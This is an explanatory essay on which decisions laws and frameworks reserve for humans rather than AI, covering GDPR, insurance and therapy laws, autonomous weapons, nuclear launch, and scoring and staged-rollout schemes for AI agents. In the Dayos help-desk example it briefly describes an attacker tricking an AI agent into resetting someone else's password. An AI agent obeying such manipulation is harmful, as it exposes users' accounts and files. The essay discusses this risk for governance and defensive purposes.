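Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people in the EU a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it with safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still demand that a human intervene, give their point of view and contest the result.

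Article 22 of the GDPR is based on a 1995 directive. The European Commission's explanation of a 1992 draft shows that the rule was partly a response to expert systems. The Commission feared that people would give too much weight to a computer's apparently objective answer and give up their own responsibility. But a rule against decisions made *solely* by computer doesn't prevent this, because an employee who agrees with every answer is still technically involved.

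The EU's Court of Justice partly closed that gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit-rating company SCHUFA. It ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score in deciding whether to lend. A bank therefore can't avoid Article 22 just by having an employee pass on the result.

Since August 2025, Illinois has allowed only licensed professionals to provide therapy. They may not let AI hold therapeutic conversations with clients, make independent treatment decisions or detect emotions. AI may draft a treatment plan if the professional reviews and approves it, and may help with administrative work such as scheduling. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000. The law's stated purpose is to protect people from unqualified providers, including unregulated AI systems.

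This is a reasonable worry, since a chatbot that mishandles a suicidal client could contribute to a death. But the law also exempts religious counselling and peer support, so it lets some people without a licence do similar work but not a chatbot with strong trial results. Utah responded to the same risk in 2025 with a law that requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI and limits what companies may do with users' data, but does not ban the chatbots.

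Since January 2025, California has barred health insurers from letting AI deny, delay or change care on the grounds that it is medically unnecessary. A doctor or another qualified professional must make that decision after considering the patient's history and circumstances. Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas have passed related laws.

The California rule restricts refusals but lets insurers approve care automatically. This makes sense because a wrong approval costs the insurer money, while a wrong refusal may harm a patient's health. Refusing also saves the insurer money, so it has less reason than the patient to look for wrong refusals. The rule therefore allows automated decisions where the party that chose the system pays for its errors.

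A doctor's signature alone would be weak protection. ProPublica reported in 2023 that over two months, doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 payment requests flagged by software, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report. California's requirement to consider the individual patient is meant to prevent such quick denials, but it sets no minimum time, and an outsider would find it hard to show what a doctor had considered.

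Government agencies also write rules for themselves, which are easier to change than statutes. The US Department of Homeland Security bars its staff from relying solely on AI for arrests, searches, civil penalties or refusals of benefits. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that a revised directive now lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including its bans on certain uses. The officer must document the reasons and still obey the law and government-wide policy. Because one official can waive the rule, it protects people facing arrest less than a statute would.

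### Autonomous weapons

The AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes, so its criteria don't apply to weapons. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without anyone approving the strike. According to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the person who activates one may not know exactly what it will hit, when or where.

The law of war applies to autonomous weapons as it does to all others. Armed forces must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. These judgements are specific to each situation, and the right answer often depends on what a commander could reasonably have known. Nobody has a large set of cases with agreed answers for testing a machine.

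A 2023 Defense Department directive requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). US policy does not require a person to approve each strike. "Appropriate" can mean approving every target, or choosing an area and a time and letting the weapon select and strike targets within them.

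The policy is also changing. In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI*. The deadline passed in early September, but no new version appears to have been published by early December. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a targeting doctrine that the military revised in April without announcing it. The doctrine foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and raises the possibility that the speed of war will require complete autonomy. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions.

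These positions are compatible, because one describes present practice and the other a possible future. Planning for that future has begun. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and a memo sets deadlines for it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

Anthropic sought contractual assurances that the military would not use its models in fully autonomous weapons, but Hegseth insisted that the Pentagon be free to use them for any purpose it considered lawful. When the administration moved to stop federal agencies from using Claude, Anthropic sued. The June memorandum tells agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. A supplier's conditions are therefore an unreliable substitute for a law.

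International rules on autonomous weapons are still under discussion. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. At a conference that ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, its member countries agreed to spend two years developing an instrument on autonomous weapons. According to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), government experts will recommend whether it should be legally binding.

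Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The convention has 128 members and works by consensus, so one country can block a decision. The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty finished by the end of 2026.

The International Committee of the Red Cross has called for two bans on autonomous weapons, for different reasons. The first would prohibit weapons whose effects are unpredictable, so engineers could in principle avoid it by building a more predictable weapon. The second would prohibit weapons that directly target people, however well they work. A country could accept the first ban without accepting the second, and distinguishing them could help negotiators see which disagreements better testing might resolve.

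### Nuclear launch

Among the decisions that governments reserve for people, the case for doing so is strongest for nuclear launch. A wrong launch could kill millions and could not be undone. No trial could show that a machine would make the decision well, and with no cases to count, the rule of three cannot put an upper limit on the machine's error rate.

In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system showed five American missiles on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five, and reported a false alarm. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected off clouds. The incident shows the value of someone who knows that the system can be wrong and can ask whether its answer makes sense. It doesn't prove that people are reliable, since another officer might have decided differently.

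A government might still want automatic retaliation in case an attack killed its leaders or left them only minutes to respond. Submarines that can survive a first strike weaken that argument, because a country that has them can wait to check whether an attack is real before responding.

The US Nuclear Posture Review of 2022 promised a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" matters because a person who decides based on a false AI warning may be no safer than a machine that decides alone. International statements have been less precise, and some are known only from reports of conversations.

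| Date | Content | Form |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Presidents Biden and Xi affirm human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | White House statement, echoed in China's official summary |
| September 2026 | The US and China agree to set up a channel for AI incidents | Statements by both governments |
| 19 November 2026 | Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin reaffirm that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" | Joint written declaration |
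| 19 November 2026 | Xi tells Trump that the two countries should keep AI under human control | Report by China's state news agency |
| 20 November 2026 | Trump and Xi agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI | US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, in a television interview |

In 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms* (2024) called their statement the first of its kind between the two countries. The statement covers only the decision itself, not the warning systems that inform it.

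The agreement that Bessent described is much broader, but according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement released after the talks included it. Its scope is also unclear. In the same interview, Bessent referred to "any military decisions", "major military actions" and launching a "major military operation", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The last version would allow an autonomous drone to choose its own targets once a person had started the operation. Requiring humans to be "involved" could also mean much less than requiring their approval.

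Without a written text, neither country can point to a commitment that the other has broken. The written declaration on nuclear war, described in News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026), is not a substitute.

### Harm, politics and professions

The potential for harm explains some of these rules well. The California insurance rule applies to the decisions that hurt patients, Article 22 applies only to decisions with significant effects, and few decisions could do more harm than a nuclear launch.

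The severity of possible harm does not fully explain how strictly the law limits AI. Driverless taxis can kill people, but they are covered by vehicle laws, and the high-risk duties in the EU AI Act mostly don't apply to them directly. A program that sorts job applications is on the Act's high-risk list. This makes administrative sense because vehicle regulators already existed. Autonomous weapons, which are built to kill, are subject to some of the weakest specific limits.

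Politics better explains the limits on weapons. The countries that opposed a quick binding treaty include some of the largest military powers, which would give up the most by accepting one. Countries agree more easily to limits that require them to give up little. Leaders who already intend to keep launch decisions for themselves lose nothing by promising to do so, but a ban on autonomous drones would take away a weapon they expect to need.

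Professional groups also influence these laws. The Illinois chapter of the National Association of Social Workers supported the state's therapy law, and the California Medical Association sponsored the insurance law. Truck drivers have had less success. California's legislature voted in 2023 and 2024 to require a trained person in heavy driverless trucks, but the governor vetoed both bills. Drivers have no licensing board comparable to those of doctors or therapists, and lawmakers already know how to write rules that reserve work for licensed professionals.

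A profession's support for a rule is a reason to ask what evidence would change it, though the rule may still be right, since therapists are well placed to know how therapy can go badly. If the Illinois law is meant to protect clients from bad treatment, lawmakers could allow supervised trials and permit systems that prove safe, much as Utah is doing with prescriptions. If they instead believe that therapy should be a relationship between two people, trial results are irrelevant, and lawmakers should defend that belief openly, including to people who can't find or afford a therapist.

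## Combining the criteria into a decision

A task often does well on some criteria and poorly on others. For example, patients may badly need a service for which developers have almost no test cases, and someone then has to decide whether the need makes up for the lack of test cases. One way to decide is to add up scores across the criteria, so that any strength can offset any weakness. Another is to set gates, which are minimum requirements that a task must meet however well it scores elsewhere.

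### Adding up scores or setting gates

Suppose an agency scores two domains from 0 to 10 on five equally weighted criteria, where 10 is always best.

| Criterion | Domain A | Domain B |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable answers | 9 | 7 |
| Tolerable errors | 9 | 7 |
| Obtainable evidence | 1 | 7 |
| Working fallback | 9 | 7 |
| Need | 9 | 7 |
| Mean | 7.4 | 7.0 |
| With a minimum of 4 on every criterion | Rejected | Accepted |

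Domain A might be responding to a kind of emergency that happens once every few years. Everyone can see afterwards whether the system acted well, but developers have almost nothing to test it on. Adding the scores favours A, but requiring at least 4 on each criterion rules it out.

Changing the weights only partly solves the problem. If evidence has weight *w* and the other criteria share the rest equally, A scores 9 − 8*w*, which is below B's 7 only if *w* is above a quarter. If A had 10s on everything else, *w* would have to be above a third. A's high scores are also less reliable than they look, because an agency with almost no evidence is guessing when it gives A a 9 for tolerable errors. Averaging the evidence score with scores that depend on it makes little sense.

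Gates have their own faults. If the minimum score is 4, a domain that scores 4 on everything passes, while one with four 9s and a 3 fails, so one rater's opinion about a single point can decide the outcome. People who want a project approved will learn to score it 4 instead of 3. Errors also accumulate, so if five gates each independently reject 10% of suitable domains, 41% of suitable domains will fail at least one.

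*Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) proposes a compromise for AI agents. It rates an agent's behaviour in tests, the quality of the information it works with, its compliance with rules, and the organisation's control over it. It combines these with a geometric mean (the nth root of the product of n ratings), so a very low rating pulls the result down sharply. The geometric mean of A's scores is 5.8, well below B's 7.0. But if A scored 3 for evidence instead of 1, its geometric mean would be 7.2 and it would again rank above B.

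Bousetouane therefore also adds gates. A critical safety failure or a prohibited use keeps the final score below the pass mark, and missing evidence blocks release until someone supplies it. Bousetouane works for ProofAgent.ai, which makes the testing software that calculates the score. The supporting study, in healthcare and finance, examined whether agents with lower scores had more failures on unseen tests from the same software. It can't show whether agents with high scores do less harm in use.

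Safety regulators have combined gates with weighing for decades. Britain's Health and Safety Executive divided risk into three regions in a 1992 document on nuclear power stations, according to its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*. BowTiePro's *What is ALARP?* explains that the top region is unacceptable "whatever the benefits" and the bottom region is broadly acceptable. In between, operators must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which requires them to weigh costs. An agency choosing domains for AI could similarly apply a few gates first and use scores only to rank the domains that pass, much as Slagle and Wick did with their discard rule and weighted average.

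### Which criteria should be gates

A criterion should be mandatory if nothing else can make up for failing it. One such criterion is that people can recognise a right answer. If they can't, nobody can measure how often the system is wrong, however much the service is needed.

Evidence should also be a minimum requirement, but the amount required should depend on the possible harm. A hundred cases without a serious mistake may be enough for prescribing acne cream and far too few for prescribing insulin. A fixed minimum score of 4 out of 10 is therefore cruder than requiring tests to show that the worst error is rarer than a limit set beforehand. The requirement should also be for actual results, not just obtainable ones. Michigan's unemployment agency could have cheaply checked a sample of its software's fraud findings, so its domain would have scored well on whether evidence was obtainable,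 even though the agency hadn't obtained it.

A working fallback should usually be a strict requirement, because someone has to take the cases the system hands off, and every case if it breaks down. But where the alternative is no service at all, this requirement could exclude the places that need the system most. A fairer requirement there is that withdrawing the system must not leave people worse off than before it arrived. Withdrawal would do so if, for example, the only local specialist had left while the system was in use.

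High stakes should raise the amount of evidence required, but they should not be a gate by themselves. Such a gate would rule out the collision avoidance system that saves unconscious fighter pilots. Need works better as a score than as a gate, because giving AI an unneeded task wastes money but may not hurt anyone. Human review is a change to the system, worth adding wherever tests show that it reduces harm. A legal ban is a gate whether or not the agency agrees with it.

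### Singapore's framework

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has written one of the most detailed official guides to choosing work for AI agents, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The country's digital ministry, MDDI, announced it in January 2026 as the first in the world to guide businesses comprehensively on deploying agents (*Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). IMDA published a new version in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework divides the factors to consider into those that affect how bad a failure would be and those that affect how likely it is.

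| Severity of a failure | Likelihood of a failure |
|---|---|
| How much error the domain tolerates | How freely the agent plans its own work |
| Access to sensitive data | How complex the task is |
| Access to outside systems | Exposure to outside systems that may contain hostile instructions |
| Whether the agent can change data or only read it, and how many kinds of action it can take | Whether an outside company supplies or runs the agent |
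| Whether people can easily reverse its actions | How complex the whole system is, for example if several agents interact |

IMDA does not weight these factors or set a pass mark, and leaves each organisation to decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable. The list covers harm and reversibility well, but omits whether anyone can check the agent's answers and how much evidence is available. IMDA treats testing as a step after choosing the use, but an organisation that can't test a use should probably not choose it.

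In one of the framework's examples, the software company Dayos turned such factors into rules when it replaced its internal IT help desk system with an agent. Dayos first scored every type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether it could be undone, and whether a person could realistically check each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, although the employee who asked for help confirms the solution. An engineer must approve the agent's fixes for another 30%. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

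Dayos rates password resets as low in severity and fully reversible, which is debatable because an attacker who tricked the agent into resetting someone else's password could copy files before anyone noticed. A reviewer looks at a sample of these cases every two weeks, which may be too late.

Beyond IMDA's own judgement, the framework is supported only by consultation and by examples like this one, which companies supply about themselves. The Dayos example includes annual savings of $121,000 in licence fees but no error rate. The framework may soon change again, since CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026) reported in October that the government was reviewing and strengthening its rules for more autonomous agents.

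### Disqualifying conditions and earned autonomy

Two academic proposals from 2026 come closer to giving a definite yes or no. Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, want software teams to justify an agent before they build one. A task is a strong candidate if it meets most of six criteria:

- Nobody can fix the steps in advance.
- The information is unstructured, such as clinical notes.
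- The work involves acting in several computer systems.
- People can check progress before harm occurs.
- The team can limit the possible harm.
- The team states beforehand how much better than the present method the agent must be.

Some conditions rule out an agent no matter how many criteria it meets. These include outcomes that nobody can verify, irreversible or high-stakes actions, and a fixed procedure that already works well enough.

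Arora and colleagues apply this to an agent that prepares patients to leave hospital. The agent meets all six criteria, even though a mistake with medicines could injure a patient, because a clinician must approve every discharge. It is therefore an adviser, and its safety depends on whether clinicians catch its mistakes.

Requiring a target in advance is useful, but the target in this example is hard to test. The agent must cut delays and medication errors by at least 20% over 90 patients. If 30% of discharges contained an error before, 90 patients would have about 27 discharges with errors without the agent, and about 22 if the agent just met its target. Even if the agent had no effect, there would be 22 or fewer about 15% of the time.

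The criteria are also designed to show whether a task needs an agent or only simpler software, which is a different question from whether a machine should act alone. IDx-DR, the eye screening program, follows fixed steps and reads one kind of input, so it would fail several of the criteria. Arora and colleagues consulted two senior practitioners and worked through two invented examples. They name testing on real systems as the next step.

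Bara (2026), in *HAIF*, describes a method for office teams that rates each task on four things: how well defined it is, how easily people can verify the output, what an error would cost, and how well the AI has already done this type of task. A matrix converts the ratings into a level of autonomy. These are some of its rows:

| Task and record | Low cost of error | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
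| Well defined, easy to verify, mature record | Level 4 | Level 3 | Level 2 |
| Well defined, easy to verify, established record | Level 3 | Level 2 | Level 2 |
| Moderately defined and verifiable, established record | Level 2 | Level 2 | Level 1 |
| Poorly defined or hard to verify | Level 1 | Level 1 | No AI |
| No record yet | Level 1, as a pilot | Level 1, as a pilot | No AI |

At level 1 the AI helps a person do the work, and at level 2 a person reviews everything it produces. At level 3 people check a sample afterwards, and at level 4 the AI works alone within set limits, with occasional audits.

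An AI can improve its record only by working at lower levels, however impressive its general abilities are. Bara recommends at least three work cycles before a move to level 2, five more before level 3 and eight more before level 4. The AI moves down immediately after a critical error, and any team member can order the move.

Counting cases is more informative than counting cycles. A team that does ten such tasks per cycle would review 50 outputs at level 2. If it then checked a fifth of its level 3 work, the starting rate Bara suggests, it would review 16 more. Even if all 66 were correct, the error rate could be about 4.5%.

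Under this matrix, work where errors have serious consequences always requires full human review. That is sensible for an office team with no trial data, but it would have required a doctor to sign off on IDx-DR's results whatever its trial showed. Bara has not tested the method in the field and describes its thresholds as informed estimates.

### Expanding in stages

Most high-stakes domains can't supply enough evidence before release, so a strict evidence gate would keep every system out, including good ones. Staged expansion avoids this by applying the gate to a small set of conditions at a time:

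1. **Limit the conditions.** The operator chooses a place, a group of users and a set of actions where mistakes do least harm. When Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, introduced AI coding assistants in October 2025, it gave them only to its own staff, for low-risk systems, and did not let them connect to outside tools.
2. **Write down the rules before seeing any results.** These include the error rate that allows expansion, the one that forces a retreat, and who can order the retreat. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) recommends deciding at this point which of an agent's decisions need review beforehand, which need it afterwards, and which need none.
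3. **Measure against an independent answer.** For eye screening, that means having specialists examine some of the patients whom the program cleared.
4. **Widen one condition at a time.** If a clinic changes its camera and its patients in the same month and accuracy falls, nobody can tell which change was responsible.
5. **Retreat when the rules require it.** The operator returns to the last set of conditions with a good record, and investigates before trying again.

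Suppose an operator will accept at most one serious error per 1,000 cases, and each stage covers 3,000 cases. If there are no serious errors, the operator expands, because the rule of three puts the error rate below the limit. If there are seven or more, the operator retreats. A system exactly at the limit would have only about a 3% chance of seven or more errors, while a system with four times that error rate would have a 95% chance. If there are one to six errors, the operator stays at the same stage and collects more cases.

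Seven errors are too many if each one is a death. For the worst outcomes, a single event should at least pause expansion. But withdrawing a system completely can also do harm if the fallback is worse. Removing all of Waymo's cars after one crash would probably lead to more injuries, given their record on city streets. California instead barred them from freeways, where the problems had occurred.

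Some events should send a system back a stage even if it has a perfect record. IMDA advises organisations to define which changes trigger a new review, such as an updated model, a modified tool, a different kind of user or a change in the law. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for clear criteria for releasing, updating and retracting agents that fit the agents' autonomy and the sensitivity of the domain.

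An operator can reverse a handover only while the fallback still exists. For example, an employer that dismisses its examiners after a successful first stage can't return to them if the second stage fails. The savings that justify a system often come from such dismissals, so the operator may have to delay the dismissals until the later stages are complete.

### Four domains compared

The table applies the gates to four domains.

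| | Eye screening | Driverless taxis | Unemployment-fraud findings | Child-protection risk scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone recognise a right answer? | Yes, graders with better photographs can | Yes for crashes, which are obvious | Only by investigating, because fraud depends on intent | Often not, because nobody sees what would have happened to a child whom the agency removed |
| Do test results show that serious errors are rare enough? | Yes for the average patient, less clearly for small groups | Yes for injuries on city streets, but not for deaths or for freeways | No. Michigan reversed 85% of the software-only findings it reviewed | No. Forecasts of other family outcomes six years ahead were poor, and a random trial would endanger children |
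| Can people limit the harm? | Mostly, if the patient returns for the next screening | Partly, by keeping cars out of conditions they handle badly | Only if claimants learn of the finding before the agency takes their money | Rarely. Both a missed danger and a needless separation can do lasting damage |
| Is there a fallback? | A specialist, often after a wait | Human drivers | Examiners, if the agency keeps enough of them | Caseworkers |
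| Result | Act alone, for the patients and cameras tested | Act alone on tested city streets | Flag discrepancies for an examiner to investigate | Leave the decision to caseworkers, and test whether the score helps them |

Three of the four results allow a system to do part of the domain's work alone or prepare it for a person. Child-protection scores do worst because they fail the criteria on the right answer, the evidence and the harm. A risk score might still improve caseworkers' decisions, but an agency would have to compare their decisions with and without it to find out.

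The fraud software would look much better if its scores were added or averaged. With 8s for obtainable evidence, fallback and need, and 3s for checkable answers and tolerable errors, its mean would be 6.0. If each criterion required at least a 4, the software would fail on both checkable answers and tolerable errors.

Gates are easier to apply to cases whose outcome is known. Michigan's software would have failed the gates even in 2013, because a claimant's silence was never good evidence of intent. Driverless taxis are a harder case, since no developer could have shown before release that they were safe. A strict evidence gate would have kept them off the road, and their safety record would not exist. That record is the best argument for combining gates with staged expansion.

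### Where people use agents now

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examines what work people already give to AI, using 177,436 publicly available tools that let agents read data, analyse it or take action in other systems. The tools date from November 2024 to February 2026. Software and other IT work accounts for 67% of them, and packages that mainly serve such work account for 90% of downloads.

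This is roughly the pattern the gates would produce. Programmers can test code, restore an earlier version and do the work themselves if the agent fails. In high-stakes occupations, tools mostly support less risky parts of the job. Medical tools, for example, process images but don't authorise prescriptions. But the pattern doesn't show that anyone applied such criteria, because programmers build most tools and start with their own work.

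Agents are also gaining power to act. Tools that make changes, such as editing files or sending emails, rose from 27% to 65% of downloads over the 16 months. Payments are the worst fit for the gates. The number of tool packages that can make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, and Stein notes a trend towards cryptocurrency, where payments are harder to reverse.

Downloads measure use only roughly, since a developer may install a tool and never run it. The study also leaves out companies' private tools, which could include some of the riskiest.

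In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied 249,834 conversations with the chatbot Claude from April and May 2026. Of those that involved a task, 44% were "consequential", meaning hard to undo or affecting outsiders, and 12% were high-stakes. In legal and financial guidance, about 24% were high-stakes.

People mostly kept control of this work, leading in 72% of conversations. The AI worked with little or no human input in 18% of conversations overall, but in 59% of those about creating presentations and only 5% of those about personal medical guidance. Users also copied the AI's answer unchanged less often as the stakes rose, from 21% of the most trivial tasks to 13% of high-stakes ones. However, they reworked its answers less often on high-stakes tasks than on consequential ones, which may mean that some lacked the knowledge to do so.

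The study covers only the chatbot, where a person has to act on the answer before it affects anyone else. It excludes Anthropic's agent products, where autonomous work is more likely. Anthropic supplied the data, and its model Claude labelled the conversations. The researchers adjusted the labelling instructions until Claude's labels matched human judgement on ten sample conversations per question, which is a very small check.

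Together, the studies suggest that people usually consult AI about high-stakes work and let agents act mainly on software. The growth of payment tools is a sign that this may change.

### Who should decide

A developer gains financially if its system is approved, and so does an operator that expects to save on staff. Both also know the system best, so regulators need their evidence, but developers and operators may be selective about what they show. Arora and colleagues cite an index of 30 deployed agents, in which 25 had disclosed no internal safety evaluation and 23 had no third-party testing.

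Independent testing is the usual remedy. AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026) reports that Singapore launched an accreditation scheme in October for firms that test AI applications. The first five accredited firms are AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. Accreditation lasts a year and covers only the kinds of testing a firm has shown it can do.

Accreditation can show that a tester is competent, but a tester is not fully independent if the company being tested chooses and pays it. A strict tester may lose customers to a lenient one. A regulator could reduce this pressure by assigning testers and charging companies a fee. It could also require companies to publish every result, so they couldn't hire several testers and show only the best report.

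The IDx-DR trial is a good model for separating the roles. The company paid for the trial, but an outside contractor kept it away from the results and the FDA made the decision, so the company didn't have to be disinterested.

Regulators are biased toward refusal because people blame an official who approves a system that kills someone, but seldom notice the patients who go without care when an official refuses one. With each approval or refusal, a regulator should therefore have to publish an estimate of what happens to people under the present arrangement.

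People who could be harmed should help set the limits on errors. Testers can measure how often fraud software accuses innocent claimants, but those measurements can't determine how many false accusations are acceptable per dollar recovered. In Michigan, the agency that collected the money effectively made that choice. Claimants' representatives would probably have set a much lower limit, and they would have had a strong reason to ask for the error rate before the software went into use.
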